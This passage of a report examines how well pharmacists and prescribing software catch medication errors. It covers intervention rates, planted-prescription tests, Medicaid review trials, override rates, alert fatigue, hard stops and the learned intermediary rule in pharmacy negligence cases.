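The reported rate depends as much on the denominator as on the definition. A Danish study of similar packs found an intervention rate of 0.85%. It counted every fortnightly order, while the Norwegian researchers counted only the occasions when a patient's treatment changed and a pharmacist looked at the prescription. *Benchmarking hospital clinical pharmacy practice using standardised key performance indicators (KPIs)* (Cossart, Canning and colleagues, 2024) reports that hospital dispensaries in Queensland handled 2,144 prescription sheets in a week, each with up to ten prescriptions. Pharmacists changed 24 of the sheets before dispensing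 but recorded 205 problems across all the sheets.

Hochhold, Nørgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Identification, classification, and documentation of drug related problems in community pharmacy practice*, reviewed 67 European studies and found no standard way to identify or classify drug-related problems. The table includes three of those studies.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
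| Norway (Josendal and colleagues) | Multidose prescriptions with an intervention, per pharmacist check | 11.3% |
| Denmark (cited by Josendal and colleagues) | Errors on multidose prescriptions, per fortnightly order | 0.85% |
| Queensland (Cossart and colleagues) | Prescription sheets changed before dispensing | 1.1% |
| Queensland (Cossart and colleagues) | Problems recorded per 100 sheets | 9.6 |
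| Netherlands (in Hochhold and colleagues) | Prescriptions changed for the better | 0.49% |
| Sweden (in Hochhold and colleagues) | Patients with a drug-related problem | 2.5% |
| Germany (in Hochhold and colleagues) | Patients with a drug-related problem | 18.0% |

Reported intervention rates vary partly because of local rules. *Pharmacists' Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards*, a study of a Malaysian hospital, cites rates from 0.68% to 45.1% and notes that pharmacists make some interventions only because a policy requires them or because the hospital has switched drug brands.

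The 11 Norwegian pharmacies all used the same form, yet their rates ranged from 2.2% to 38.2%. Since the pharmacists filled in the form themselves, some of that gap may reflect how conscientiously they did so.

### How many errors there were to catch

To measure how many errors pharmacists catch, someone other than the pharmacist has to find the errors. Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020) produced the best-known national figure, an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*. They multiplied error rates from earlier studies by the number of times someone in the health service prescribed, dispensed, gave or monitored a drug.

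The 237 million includes errors from all these stages, so a doctor's wrong dose still counts even if a pharmacist corrects it. Prescribing accounts for 21% of the total, and 72% of all errors had little or no potential for harm. Elliott and colleagues had no data on what share of the errors reached patients, so the estimate can't show how many errors pharmacists stopped.

Prescribing errors affected 4.2% of the items prescribed in English primary care. If pharmacists make clinically relevant interventions on fewer than 1% of prescriptions, and every intervention corrects a real error, they would catch at most about a quarter of errors. About half of the English errors were minor, and a pharmacist might reasonably leave those alone. Excluding minor errors raises the maximum to just under half. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different countries and from studies that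 define an error differently. American studies from around 1990, in which clinical pharmacists reviewed the prescriptions, found problems in only 0.8% to 2.6% of them. If the true error rate is near the low end of that range, pharmacists could be catching nearly all errors.

Hospital studies can give better figures because researchers can go through the charts. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995) followed all 4,031 adult admissions to 11 units in two American hospitals over six months. It counted errors that harmed a patient or could have. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors that arose when a doctor ordered a drug, but none of those that arose when a nurse gave it, because nobody was left to check by that stage.

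Pharmacists seem to have made only a small share of the interceptions. In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, a companion analysis of the same units, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) attributed 86% of the interceptions to nurses. If the same split applied to doctors' orders alone, pharmacists would have caught fewer than 7% of the faulty ones. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers relied partly on staff to report what they had seen. They would have missed an interception if a pharmacist settled a doubt with a quick call and forgot to mention it.

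Westbrook, Li and colleagues did a stricter audit at two Australian hospitals. They found 539 clinically important prescribing errors in the records, then looked for any sign that staff had noticed them. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists together had detected 118, or 22%. Macquarie University's summary of the research, *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, adds that the number of incidents staff reported was unrelated to the number of errors the auditors found.

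That finding is a reason to distrust interception rates that come from incident reports. *The nature, severity and causes of medication incidents* covers 1,013 incidents that Australian community pharmacies reported over 30 months, and 831 of them (82%) were near misses. That percentage is not the share of all errors that the pharmacies stopped, because errors that nobody noticed were never reported.

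### A second look at orders that software has passed

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, describe a hospital centre in Guangxi, China, that prepares intravenous infusions. Software screens the doctors' orders and sends some back. Pharmacists then recheck orders it has approved. In 2018 they found 94 improper orders among 39,798, or 0.24%. The centre then changed its procedures, and between June 2019 and May 2020 the same pharmacists found 400 among 39,810, or 1.00%.

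If doctors prescribed equally well in both periods, pharmacists using the old procedures would have missed about three-quarters of the improper orders caught under the new ones. The most striking increase was in orders with the wrong dosing frequency, from two found in the first period to 45 in the second.

The comparison can't show which change caused the difference. During the same period, the centre updated its software, required doctors to submit most orders a day earlier, had pharmacists review approved orders by hand, and sent the doctors feedback. Chen and colleagues credit the software updates and the earlier deadline. The deadline is a plausible cause because it gave the pharmacists time to think. The software is a less likely cause because better screening should leave fewer bad orders for the pharmacists to find afterwards, unless the count also includes orders the new software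 flagged.

Nobody independently audited the orders that both the software and the pharmacists had passed, so even the 1.00% is an intervention rate, and the number of errors still missed is unknown. The study also didn't measure whether patients suffered less harm. It does show that many orders can pass an automatic screen and still look wrong to a pharmacist who has time to read them.

### Dangerous prescriptions planted on purpose

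An investigator can avoid the problem of not knowing how many prescribing errors reach pharmacies by sending test customers who each ask for a dangerous drug combination. Any pharmacy that dispenses the combination without a warning has missed an error.

In 1996, U.S. News & World Report tested whether pharmacists at 245 pharmacies in seven American cities would fill risky drug combinations. Well over half were willing to, according to an archive entry by IRE (1996), an association of investigative journalists. The magazine worked with Georgetown University's medical school, and one of the pairs was a common antihistamine and an antifungal drug that could kill when taken together, according to a second entry, IRE (2022). Pharmacists in Indianapolis were the most cautious, while more than half of those in Denver gave no warning.

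The Chicago Tribune ran a similar test over two years and published it in December 2016. ProPublica's *The Breakthrough Uncovering Danger at the Pharmacy Counter* recounts that a doctor agreed to write prescriptions for the newspaper's reporters, who took them to 255 chain and independent pharmacies. Pharmacy Daily lists several of the drug pairs, including the antibiotic clarithromycin with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and the antifungal griseofulvin with a contraceptive pill. Clarithromycin slows the body's removal of simvastatin, which can then build up and destroy muscle. Griseofulvin can make the contraceptive fail.

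Of the pharmacies tested, 52% failed, meaning they neither warned the reporter nor contacted the doctor. Capitol Fax's *Why is this still happening in the 21st century* (2016), which reprints part of the Tribune's article, gives failure rates of 63% for CVS and 30% for Walgreens, the lowest of the chains. Independent pharmacies had the highest rate, at 72%, according to MedCity News' *How is this still a thing?*. In a random sample of 255, chance would shift the overall figure by about six percentage points either way, so it can't explain a failure rate this high.

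The 52% is a miss rate for the whole process, in which software has to raise a warning, a pharmacist has to take it seriously, and someone has to speak to the patient or the doctor. The customer can't tell which of these steps failed. The test covered only a few serious interactions, so it doesn't measure how often pharmacists miss a wrong dose or an allergy. It also included no harmless prescriptions, so a pharmacy that warned every customer about everything would have scored perfectly, even though its customers would soon have started ignoring the warnings.

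After the article appeared, CVS changed its computer system to block a sale when there is a serious drug interaction until the pharmacist has warned the patient or consulted the prescriber, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pharmacy chains update safety protocols for drug interactions*.

### Time and information

Northern Public Radio reported that pharmacists told the Tribune they fill hundreds of prescriptions a day and often have little time for each. One of the reporters also blamed the large number of computer warnings, in an interview for NPR Illinois' *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016). These reasons are reasonable, but they come from people explaining a failure, and the test did not measure workload.

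The Queensland hospitals provide firmer evidence. Across the whole week, each ward pharmacist had an average of 23 patients a day to see and reviewed about 13 medication charts. At weekends, the average rose to 54 patients, but each pharmacist still reviewed only about 12 charts. Pharmacists reviewed the charts of 57.2% of inpatients each day across the whole week, and 22.9% at weekends. Pharmacists seem able to do a fairly fixed number of proper reviews a day, so when they have more patients, the extra ones don't get a review.

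The pharmacists recorded 48 problems for every 100 charts they reviewed, and they left about 4,800 daily charts unreviewed that week. At that rate, they would have missed about 2,300 problems. The true number is probably lower, since pharmacists presumably see the sickest patients first and may find on Monday some of the problems they missed on Sunday.

Reports of errors are less useful here. California now requires community pharmacies to report their medication errors, and the first results are in the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Semi-Annual Report* (2026). Most of the 9,653 reports concern the pharmacy's own mistakes, such as handing over another customer's bag, rather than doctors' errors that it failed to catch. The pharmacy was recorded as short-staffed in 15.5% of the 1,216 reports that included the staffing level, but we can't tell whether that is high without knowing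 how often these pharmacies are short-staffed on days without errors.

Better records probably help pharmacists catch errors as much as more time does. The Norwegian pharmacists had a complete list of each patient's medicines, which is unusual. They found 15% of the medication problems by comparing a new list with the old one, and another 13% because two prescriptions contradicted each other. They could have seen few of these problems from an ordinary prescription. *Medication safety among cancer in-patients in tertiary care hospitals in KPK, Pakistan* reports that, of two hospitals, the pharmacy found more errors at the one where it had full electronic access to patients' records. The hospitals differed in other ways too, so access to records may not explain the whole difference.

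### How much harm the check prevents

Elliott and colleagues estimate that avoidable drug injuries cost England's health service about £98 million a year and cause or contribute to 1,708 deaths. With broader assumptions, the figures rise to £1.6 billion and 22,303 deaths. These injuries happened despite whatever checks were in place, so the estimates measure the harm that remained, not how much pharmacists prevented.

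Researchers usually estimate prevented harm by asking experts what would have happened if the error had not been caught. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, Ranchon and colleagues had two doctors in each specialty judge the likely consequences of chemotherapy errors that staff at a French hospital had intercepted over 12 months. The study estimated that the errors would have led to 216 extra days in hospital and €92,907 in costs. The two blood specialists each put the cost at about €42,900, but the two lung specialists gave figures of €16,190 and €9,240 for the same errors. The published total uses the average of each pair's estimates, so it doesn't show this disagreement.

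Such estimates also leave out the harm a check can do. One of the California reports describes a patient who took two controlled drugs to prevent seizures. The pharmacist refused to fill the prescription because the doctor worked in another state and had no federal drug registration in California. The pharmacist had misunderstood the law, but the pharmacy manager deferred to the pharmacist's judgement. The patient had seizures and ended up in an emergency department, yet a study that counted interventions would have recorded the refusal as a success.

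A sound check can also fail to protect the patient if a later step goes wrong. In another report, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to confirm a baby's dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner. The right dose was 8 mg. The pharmacist believed a second pharmacy inside the hospital would prepare small syringes, but it didn't, and the baby received the standard 30 mg syringe.

### Trials in Iowa and Washington

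The most direct way to measure net benefit is to give some pharmacies a stronger check and see whether their patients do better. After Congress required drug use review for Medicaid patients, the federal agency in charge paid for two such trials and hired outside evaluators.

Iowa recruited 223 pharmacies to test warnings from a central computer that screened their Medicaid claims. The computer sent warnings to 110 of the pharmacies, chosen at random by area, and none to the other 113. Washington State tested payments by giving 110 pharmacies $4 or $6 for each documented service beyond routine dispensing, such as resolving a problem with a prescription. It compared them with 90 pharmacies that received only a flat monthly fee for keeping records.

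Payment increased the number of interventions that pharmacies documented in Washington. Paid pharmacies recorded 1.3 to 2.4 services per 100 prescriptions, against 0.7 to 1.0 in the comparison group, though some of the increase may simply have been better record-keeping. Iowa's warnings did not increase documented services, but pharmacies that received them withdrew slightly more claims (4.2% against 3.7%). In both states, busier pharmacies documented fewer services per prescription.

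Patients did not measurably benefit in either state. The evaluators made 45 comparisons of prescribing problems in Iowa. Twenty-six pointed towards fewer problems, but only three were statistically significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce four or five significant results in one direction or the other. In Washington, prescribing problems fell significantly in one comparison and rose significantly in three. The evaluators also found no reduction in any of the five kinds of injury they examined, which included bleeding from painkillers and falls among people taking sedatives.

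These results were less encouraging than the official view at the time. In 1996, *Prescription Drugs and Medicaid*, a report by Congress's audit office, called automated review a low-cost way to protect patients and save money. It noted that nobody had yet analysed the Iowa data. Some states calculated their own savings, as high as $22 million in New York, but they counted every withdrawn claim as money saved. The number of withdrawn claims is another count of interventions, and the doctor may have replaced the withdrawn drug with a different one the next day.

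Later evidence on harm is not much stronger. *Medication Errors in Primary Healthcare*, a 2026 review, covers 30 randomised trials of interventions to make prescribing safer in primary care. It describes the interventions' effect on hospital admissions, emergency visits and deaths as limited or uncertain. Many of the interventions involved much more than a check at the counter.

Reviewing prescriptions after the patient has taken the drug may do more to change what doctors prescribe. The evaluators of the Iowa and Washington trials also studied letters to doctors about particular patients. In Maryland, refills of the ulcer drug Zantac fell by 18 percentage points among patients named in the letters and by 2 points in a comparison group. But *The Ineffectiveness of Retrospective Drug Utilization Review* summarises a later study of Medicaid that found no measurable effect on drug use or patients'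 health. Doctors may find it easier to act on a letter about one drug and a named patient than on a routine programme that covers everything.

The Iowa and Washington trials tested whether a second set of warnings, or a small payment, improved on the review pharmacists already did. Pharmacists in the comparison groups still had a legal duty to review prescriptions, and most pharmacies already had their own screening software. The trials therefore did not compare checking with no checking, and the evaluators wrote that the results did not prove the review unnecessary.

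This evidence counts mainly against adding layers of review to the pharmacy model and judging them by how often they intervene. Washington roughly doubled its documented services without any measurable fall in prescribing problems. The value of the basic check is still uncertain. The planted prescriptions and hospital audits show that it misses many errors, but cases like the adult capsules prepared for a six-month-old show that it sometimes stops an obvious and dangerous one. Such cases may be too rare to show up in a trial of 200 pharmacies. Iowa's extra screening cost only about five cents a prescription, so it might have been worth the money even if its benefit was too small to detect.

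## Why computer warnings are overridden and what forced stops do

Iowa's extra warnings cost about five cents a prescription to produce, not counting the time pharmacists spent reading them. Somebody has to decide whether each warning matters, and most don't. Hospital doctors have the same problem because their drug-ordering software makes a similar check as they type. Most of the research on warnings comes from hospitals.

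### How the software produces a warning

The companies that sell interaction tables give each pair of drugs a severity rating. According to the Texas Vendor Drug Program, First Databank rates interactions 1 for major, 2 for moderate and 3 for minor, and the Texas Medicaid system alerts pharmacies to those rated 1 or 2. If a new order would put a patient on both drugs in a listed pair, and the pair's rating is severe enough, the software shows a warning.

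*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that the companies rating drug pairs lack patients' clinical details, so they rate each pair for a generic case. Many pairs are dangerous for some patients and harmless for others. A company is also more likely to be blamed for an injury if it leaves out a real interaction than if it adds a needless warning, so the tables probably include too many warnings.

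*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* traces false alarms at a Belgian teaching hospital to two faults. The software ignored patient data, such as heart tracings that would show whether a drug pair was disturbing the heartbeat. It also looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period. Nearly half of the hospital's 38,409 "very severe" warnings over three years concerned two kinds of blood thinner. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other, so many of these warnings were probably about drugs the patient would never take together.

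Pharmacy software can be just as crude. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, by Zhao, Schneider and Decker, describes a system that warns of duplication whenever a patient has two "active" prescriptions for drugs of the same class. A prescription counts as active until someone formally discontinues it, even if it has expired or has no refills left. A patient who changed blood pressure tablets last year can therefore trigger a warning every time she collects the new ones.

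### Why good software still gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a hospital's software checks 10,000 orders, and 1% of them are dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous orders, a figure called its sensitivity, but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 90 of the 100 dangerous orders and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 warnings, or about 8%, are for dangerous orders.

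The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × error rate) ÷ (sensitivity × error rate + false positive rate × share of sound orders)

With the numbers above, this is (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or 0.009 ÷ 0.108.

Few alerts are correct because there are 99 sound orders for every dangerous one. Catching every dangerous order would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 15%. For half the alerts to be correct, the software could flag no more than about 0.9% of sound orders.

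The share of warnings that are correct also depends on what counts as an error. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites an estimate that 1.7% of prescriptions from American pharmacies contain an error but only about 0.1% contain a clinically important one. If only the important errors count, less than 1% of the same software's warnings would be correct.

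The accuracy of real alert systems varies widely. In one set of hospital studies summarised by AHRQ, the share of alerts that were right ranged from 8% to 83%, with most results between 20% and 40%. Sensitivity, the share of real problems that triggered an alert, ranged from 38% to 91%. The most accurate systems took account of the patient's other illnesses or laboratory results, information that pharmacies often lack.

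*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. That is close to the worked example, but it probably understates how useful the alerts were when the doctor first prescribed the drugs, because the researchers looked at drugs that patients were already taking. In many cases the doctor had already dealt with the risk, for example by arranging blood tests.

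### How often people override, and whether they should

Overriding a warning means going ahead despite it, usually by clicking a button or choosing a reason from a list. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of interaction alerts. A larger review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), found a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

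In the worked example, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 92% of them, so these rates don't show that doctors are careless. The more important question is whether the dangerous orders are among the overrides, and someone has to review the patients' charts to answer it.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors judged whether the overrides were justified. The table gives the reported ranges.

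| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

The range for kidney alerts leaves out one of the review's studies, in which judges considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Judges within a study usually agreed, so the wide ranges probably reflect differences between studies in software, patients and the definition of "appropriate".

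Still, ignoring some kinds of alert seems safer than ignoring others. AHRQ PSNet, the same agency's patient safety site, describes a hospital where staff overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Almost all the overrides of duplication and allergy alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. It makes sense that doctors dismiss allergy alerts, since many recorded allergies are really side effects, as the Virginia manual warned, but failing kidneys are easier to overlook.

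The most common reasons for overriding included "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this before". A reviewer can check past tolerance against the patient's record, but "will monitor" is a promise, the same one the doctor in the lithium case made. A study that counts "will monitor" as a good reason without checking for a later blood test will make the overrides look safer than they were.

Unjustified overrides appear to harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies looked at injuries, and all five found more injuries after inappropriate overrides. In a separate antibiotic study, overdoses reached patients after staff overrode the alerts, and some patients developed symptoms (AHRQ PSNet).

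Figures from pharmacies are scarcer. Zhao and colleagues counted 93,010 alerts that 73 pharmacists overrode at nine outpatient pharmacies in the last three months of 2024, or about 1,270 per pharmacist. They did not count the alerts that pharmacists acted on, so the study gives no override rate. More than a quarter of the overridden alerts concerned food, which the pharmacists generally thought should be discussed with the patient. Only 7.4% were about drug interactions, although the system showed pharmacists only severe or contraindicated interactions.

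The pharmacists rarely explained their overrides. For 89.4% of them, they chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons on the screen. They added a written comment to only 78 of the 6,923 overridden interaction alerts. Some may have looked into the problem carefully without writing it down, but someone reading the record can't tell them from pharmacists who clicked without reading. That can matter in court, and the next section covers the Jensen case, which involved an overridden alert.

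### What repeated false alarms do

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many useless ones. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding warnings can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss the ones that could prevent harm. Users of coding agents seem to develop a similar habit with approval prompts.

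Alert fatigue is hard to measure. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of it in the research, and the override rate is a poor substitute because it also rises when the software gets worse. A better test would be whether people dismiss the same kind of correct alert more often over time.

One long record suggests that override rates don't have to rise over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about prescribing common painkillers to patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 40% of these alerts in 2020 and 40% in 2024, with slightly lower rates in between. Of the 882 overrides, 845 concerned patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and doctors may have taken this as a sign that the patient could tolerate it. Emergency doctors overrode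 only 4% of the alerts, while rheumatologists, who presumably know these painkillers well, overrode 57%.

This alert appeared only 2,361 times in five years and was based on a fact about the individual patient. Doctors may keep reading a rare and specific alert even if they have stopped reading the others. The study doesn't show whether the overrides were safe.

### One tablet becomes 38½

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of the one he was due that evening. The boy was 16, had a rare genetic disease, and had come in for a routine bowel examination, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, centered a book about computers in medicine on the case, and discussed it in an interview with UCSF (2015).

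The error began with a pharmacist's request for a correction. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* recounts that the pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to re-enter the dose as 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. For children under 40 kg, however, the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The resident typed 160 and didn't change the unit. (EyeWorld has the pharmacist entering the dose.)

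The computer multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight in kilograms, for a total of roughly 6,160 mg. Because each tablet also contained 160 mg, the number of tablets equaled his weight, about 38.5.

The software showed an overdose warning, but the resident, who had a long list of other tasks, dismissed it. The order then went back to the pharmacist, who also overrode a warning and approved the order. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) explains that the staff saw the number the pharmacist had asked for, 160, and did not notice that the unit was wrong.

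A robot then packed the tablets. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) points out that the robot had replaced a person who would have counted them by hand, and anyone counting out 38 tablets for one dose would probably have wondered why.

The nurse wondered about the tablets, but when she scanned the barcodes on the packets, the computer confirmed that the tablets matched the order. She gave them to the boy, who swallowed enough to fill half a cup. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), but he survived.

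The barcode scan correctly confirmed that the tablets matched the order, but the nurse doubted whether the order was appropriate for the patient, which the scan did not check. She could have settled the doubt by calling the pharmacist or the doctor, but both had already approved the order, and each approval made the next person less likely to question it.

### Showing fewer and better warnings

A warning about a 38-fold overdose should be hard to confuse with a warning about a slightly high dose. One way to do this is to rank alerts by severity and present each level differently. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34% at the one that didn't,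 according to a summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

The difference is large, but the study used past records from two hospitals and did not assign the designs at random. Acceptance of top-level warnings would also be exactly 100% if doctors could not override them, so the comparison may reflect the effect of a hard stop as much as the effect of ranking.

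Another way is to remove alerts that rarely matter. AHRQ describes two studies in which hospitals cut back or removed allergy alerts for penicillin and related antibiotics, with no significant rise in allergic reactions in either study.

Intensive care doctors override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides appear to be appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024), a Dutch trial, is the best test of limiting alerts to drug combinations that are especially dangerous in intensive care. The units switched to the new alerts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare patients before and after each switch while allowing for other changes over the same period.

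The trial included 9,887 patients. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, adjusted for differences between patients and units (*Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*). Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. The reduction is modest, but doctors prescribed more safely with fewer warnings, which is good evidence that the extra warnings had been doing harm.

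Whether interaction alerts in general protect patients is less clear. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of alert, and almost all the studies reported better prescribing. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) was limited to interaction alerts and to studies with a control group. It included eight studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total.

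The alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors would change what they prescribed, but they did not significantly reduce injuries from drug interactions. The estimated reduction in the odds of injury was 14%, and the data were compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. The alerts may still help, because if few interactions cause injury, even a helpful alert will prevent too few injuries for a trial to detect.

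### Warnings that a doctor cannot dismiss alone

If people dismiss warnings too easily, a hospital can use hard stops instead. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a "nearly hard stop" against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that the boy in San Francisco received. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. In another trial, reviewed by AHRQ, an ordinary warning had failed to change prescribing of drugs that interact with warfarin.

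The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and other prescribers to either the new stop or the hospitals' existing practice of having a pharmacist intervene. Prescribers who were stopped but still wanted both drugs usually had to phone the pharmacy. The researchers counted a response as successful if the prescriber did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. Across 342 alerts, the success rate was 57.2% with the stop and 13.5% without it, according to Penn Medicine.

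After six months, the university's ethics board halted the trial because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed the drugs immediately. Bleeding is a serious risk, but so is an untreated infection or clot, so a doctor may reasonably decide to give both drugs and watch the patient closely.

Four delays is a lot for a trial with 342 alerts. Still, the trial doesn't show whether the stop did more harm than good, because the board could see the delays but couldn't know how many patients would have bled without the stop. The ten-minute limit may also undercount what the pharmacists achieved, since a pharmacist could have persuaded the doctor after that.

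In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom concludes from the result that hospitals should reserve hard stops for orders with no good justification, such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. He says that very few of the millions of possible drug interactions have been shown to matter clinically.

Hard stops have worked better where wrongly stopping an order does the patient little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests unless the doctor phoned the laboratory. Doctors phoned to override only 3% of the stops, and the hospital saved $183,586 in two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. A delayed repeat test is usually just a nuisance, though a few patients will need one urgently.

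A stop can also require a missing precaution instead of blocking the treatment outright. Chemotherapy can reactivate a dormant hepatitis B infection, so patients should have a blood test first. In a study that AHRQ cites, 99.3% of patients had the test when the software required it and 40.2% when it didn't. With the requirement, more patients also received preventive treatment, and fewer had severe flare-ups of liver disease. The doctor could clear this stop by ordering a test the patient needed anyway, whereas in the warfarin trial the doctor had to give up a drug or find someone who would allow it.

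The San Francisco order was a good candidate for a hard stop by Strom's standard. No patient needs 38 Septra tablets at once, so a limit on single doses would almost never delay proper treatment. The limit would have to apply to the total milligrams after the computer multiplied the dose by the boy's weight, because the number on the screen before that step was the one everyone expected.

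## When filling a prescription as written is negligent

A pharmacist who dismisses a warning may have to defend that choice in court, usually against a negligence claim. State law governs most of these claims in the United States, so a family can lose in one state on facts that would get them a trial in another.

To succeed, they must prove that the pharmacist owed the patient a duty of care, that the pharmacist breached it by doing less than a reasonably careful pharmacist would have done, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is one a court can compensate. A pharmacist who puts the wrong tablets in a bottle has breached a duty, but isn't liable if the patient notices and takes none of them.

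A judge decides whether there is a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest. Pharmacies therefore often ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that they had no duty beyond supplying the right drug with the right label. If the judge agrees, nobody has to consider how carefully the pharmacist behaved. Most of the leading cases are appeals over these requests, so they settle whether a family may go to trial, not whether the pharmacist was at fault.

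### The learned intermediary rule

Under the learned intermediary rule, the prescribing doctor, not the drug's maker or seller, must warn the patient of the drug's general risks. The doctor is the "learned intermediary" between the company and the patient. Courts created the rule for manufacturers, who never meet the patient and can fulfill their duty to warn by giving doctors full safety information. Many states have since extended this protection to pharmacists.

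Justice Corbin (2011) gave the usual reasons in the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Kowalski v. Rose Drugs of Dardanelle, Inc*. The doctor knows the patient's condition and has already weighed the drug's risks against it. A pharmacist who then recites the dangers may frighten the patient off a treatment she needs. In the Nevada Supreme Court's opinion in *Klasch v. Walgreen Co*, Justice Parraguirre (2011) also worried that pharmacists who were liable for every side effect would keep questioning doctors to protect themselves.

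Arkansas had adopted the rule for manufacturers partly because they can hardly warn each patient directly. That reason applies poorly to pharmacists, who usually have the patient, or someone collecting for her, at the counter. The case for protecting pharmacists therefore depends mostly on the doctor knowing more than the pharmacist, which is not always true.

*Establishing a Patient-Pharmacist Relationship* (Karwaki, 2021) describes an Illinois patient who took one drug for six years. The drug carried a boxed warning, the strongest kind the US drug regulator, the FDA, requires. It advised that treatment should rarely last more than twelve weeks because of the risk of serious movement disorders. The patient developed an incurable one. The doctor, who hadn't known of the risk, settled. In 2019 an appeals court held that the pharmacist, who had supplied written information, had no duty to warn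 the patient aloud. According to the National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*, Illinois courts had already ruled that pharmacies need not judge whether a dose is excessive, and this court saw no reason to treat an excessive duration differently. The result follows from the earlier cases, but the rule's whole justification is that the doctor has weighed the risk, which this doctor could not have done.

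### Arkansas and the majority position

Kevin Curry went to a doctor in August 2005 with facial pain after a blast injury. Two days later he took his prescriptions to Rose Drugs, a pharmacy he had not used before. Its records show it filled six, including the opioids oxycodone and methadone and the sedative diazepam. Two days after that he was dead from a mixture of drugs and alcohol.

His estate argued that the pharmacy should have warned him, called the doctor or refused. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that it had no general duty to do any of these. The estate had cited the 1990 federal act that created drug use review, but the court followed a Florida court in finding that Congress had not meant to let patients sue under it. The estate also relied on a state rule that a pharmacist "shall be capable of communicating" appropriate information to patients and other professionals. The court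 read this literally, as requiring that pharmacists be able to communicate, not that they actually do so. On this view, a patient cannot sue a pharmacist for neglecting the review that federal law requires.

Two justices dissented. Chief Justice Hannah accepted that pharmacists have no general duty to warn about risks the doctor has weighed, but thought a duty might arise when something suggests that the doctor made a mistake or that someone altered the prescription. The estate's expert had testified that this combination would have set off several interaction warnings in the pharmacy's software. Justice Brown wrote that the majority expected pharmacists to act as "robots". The majority replied that it had not ruled out a duty in every case, and that there was evidence the pharmacy had talked to Curry about his drugs.

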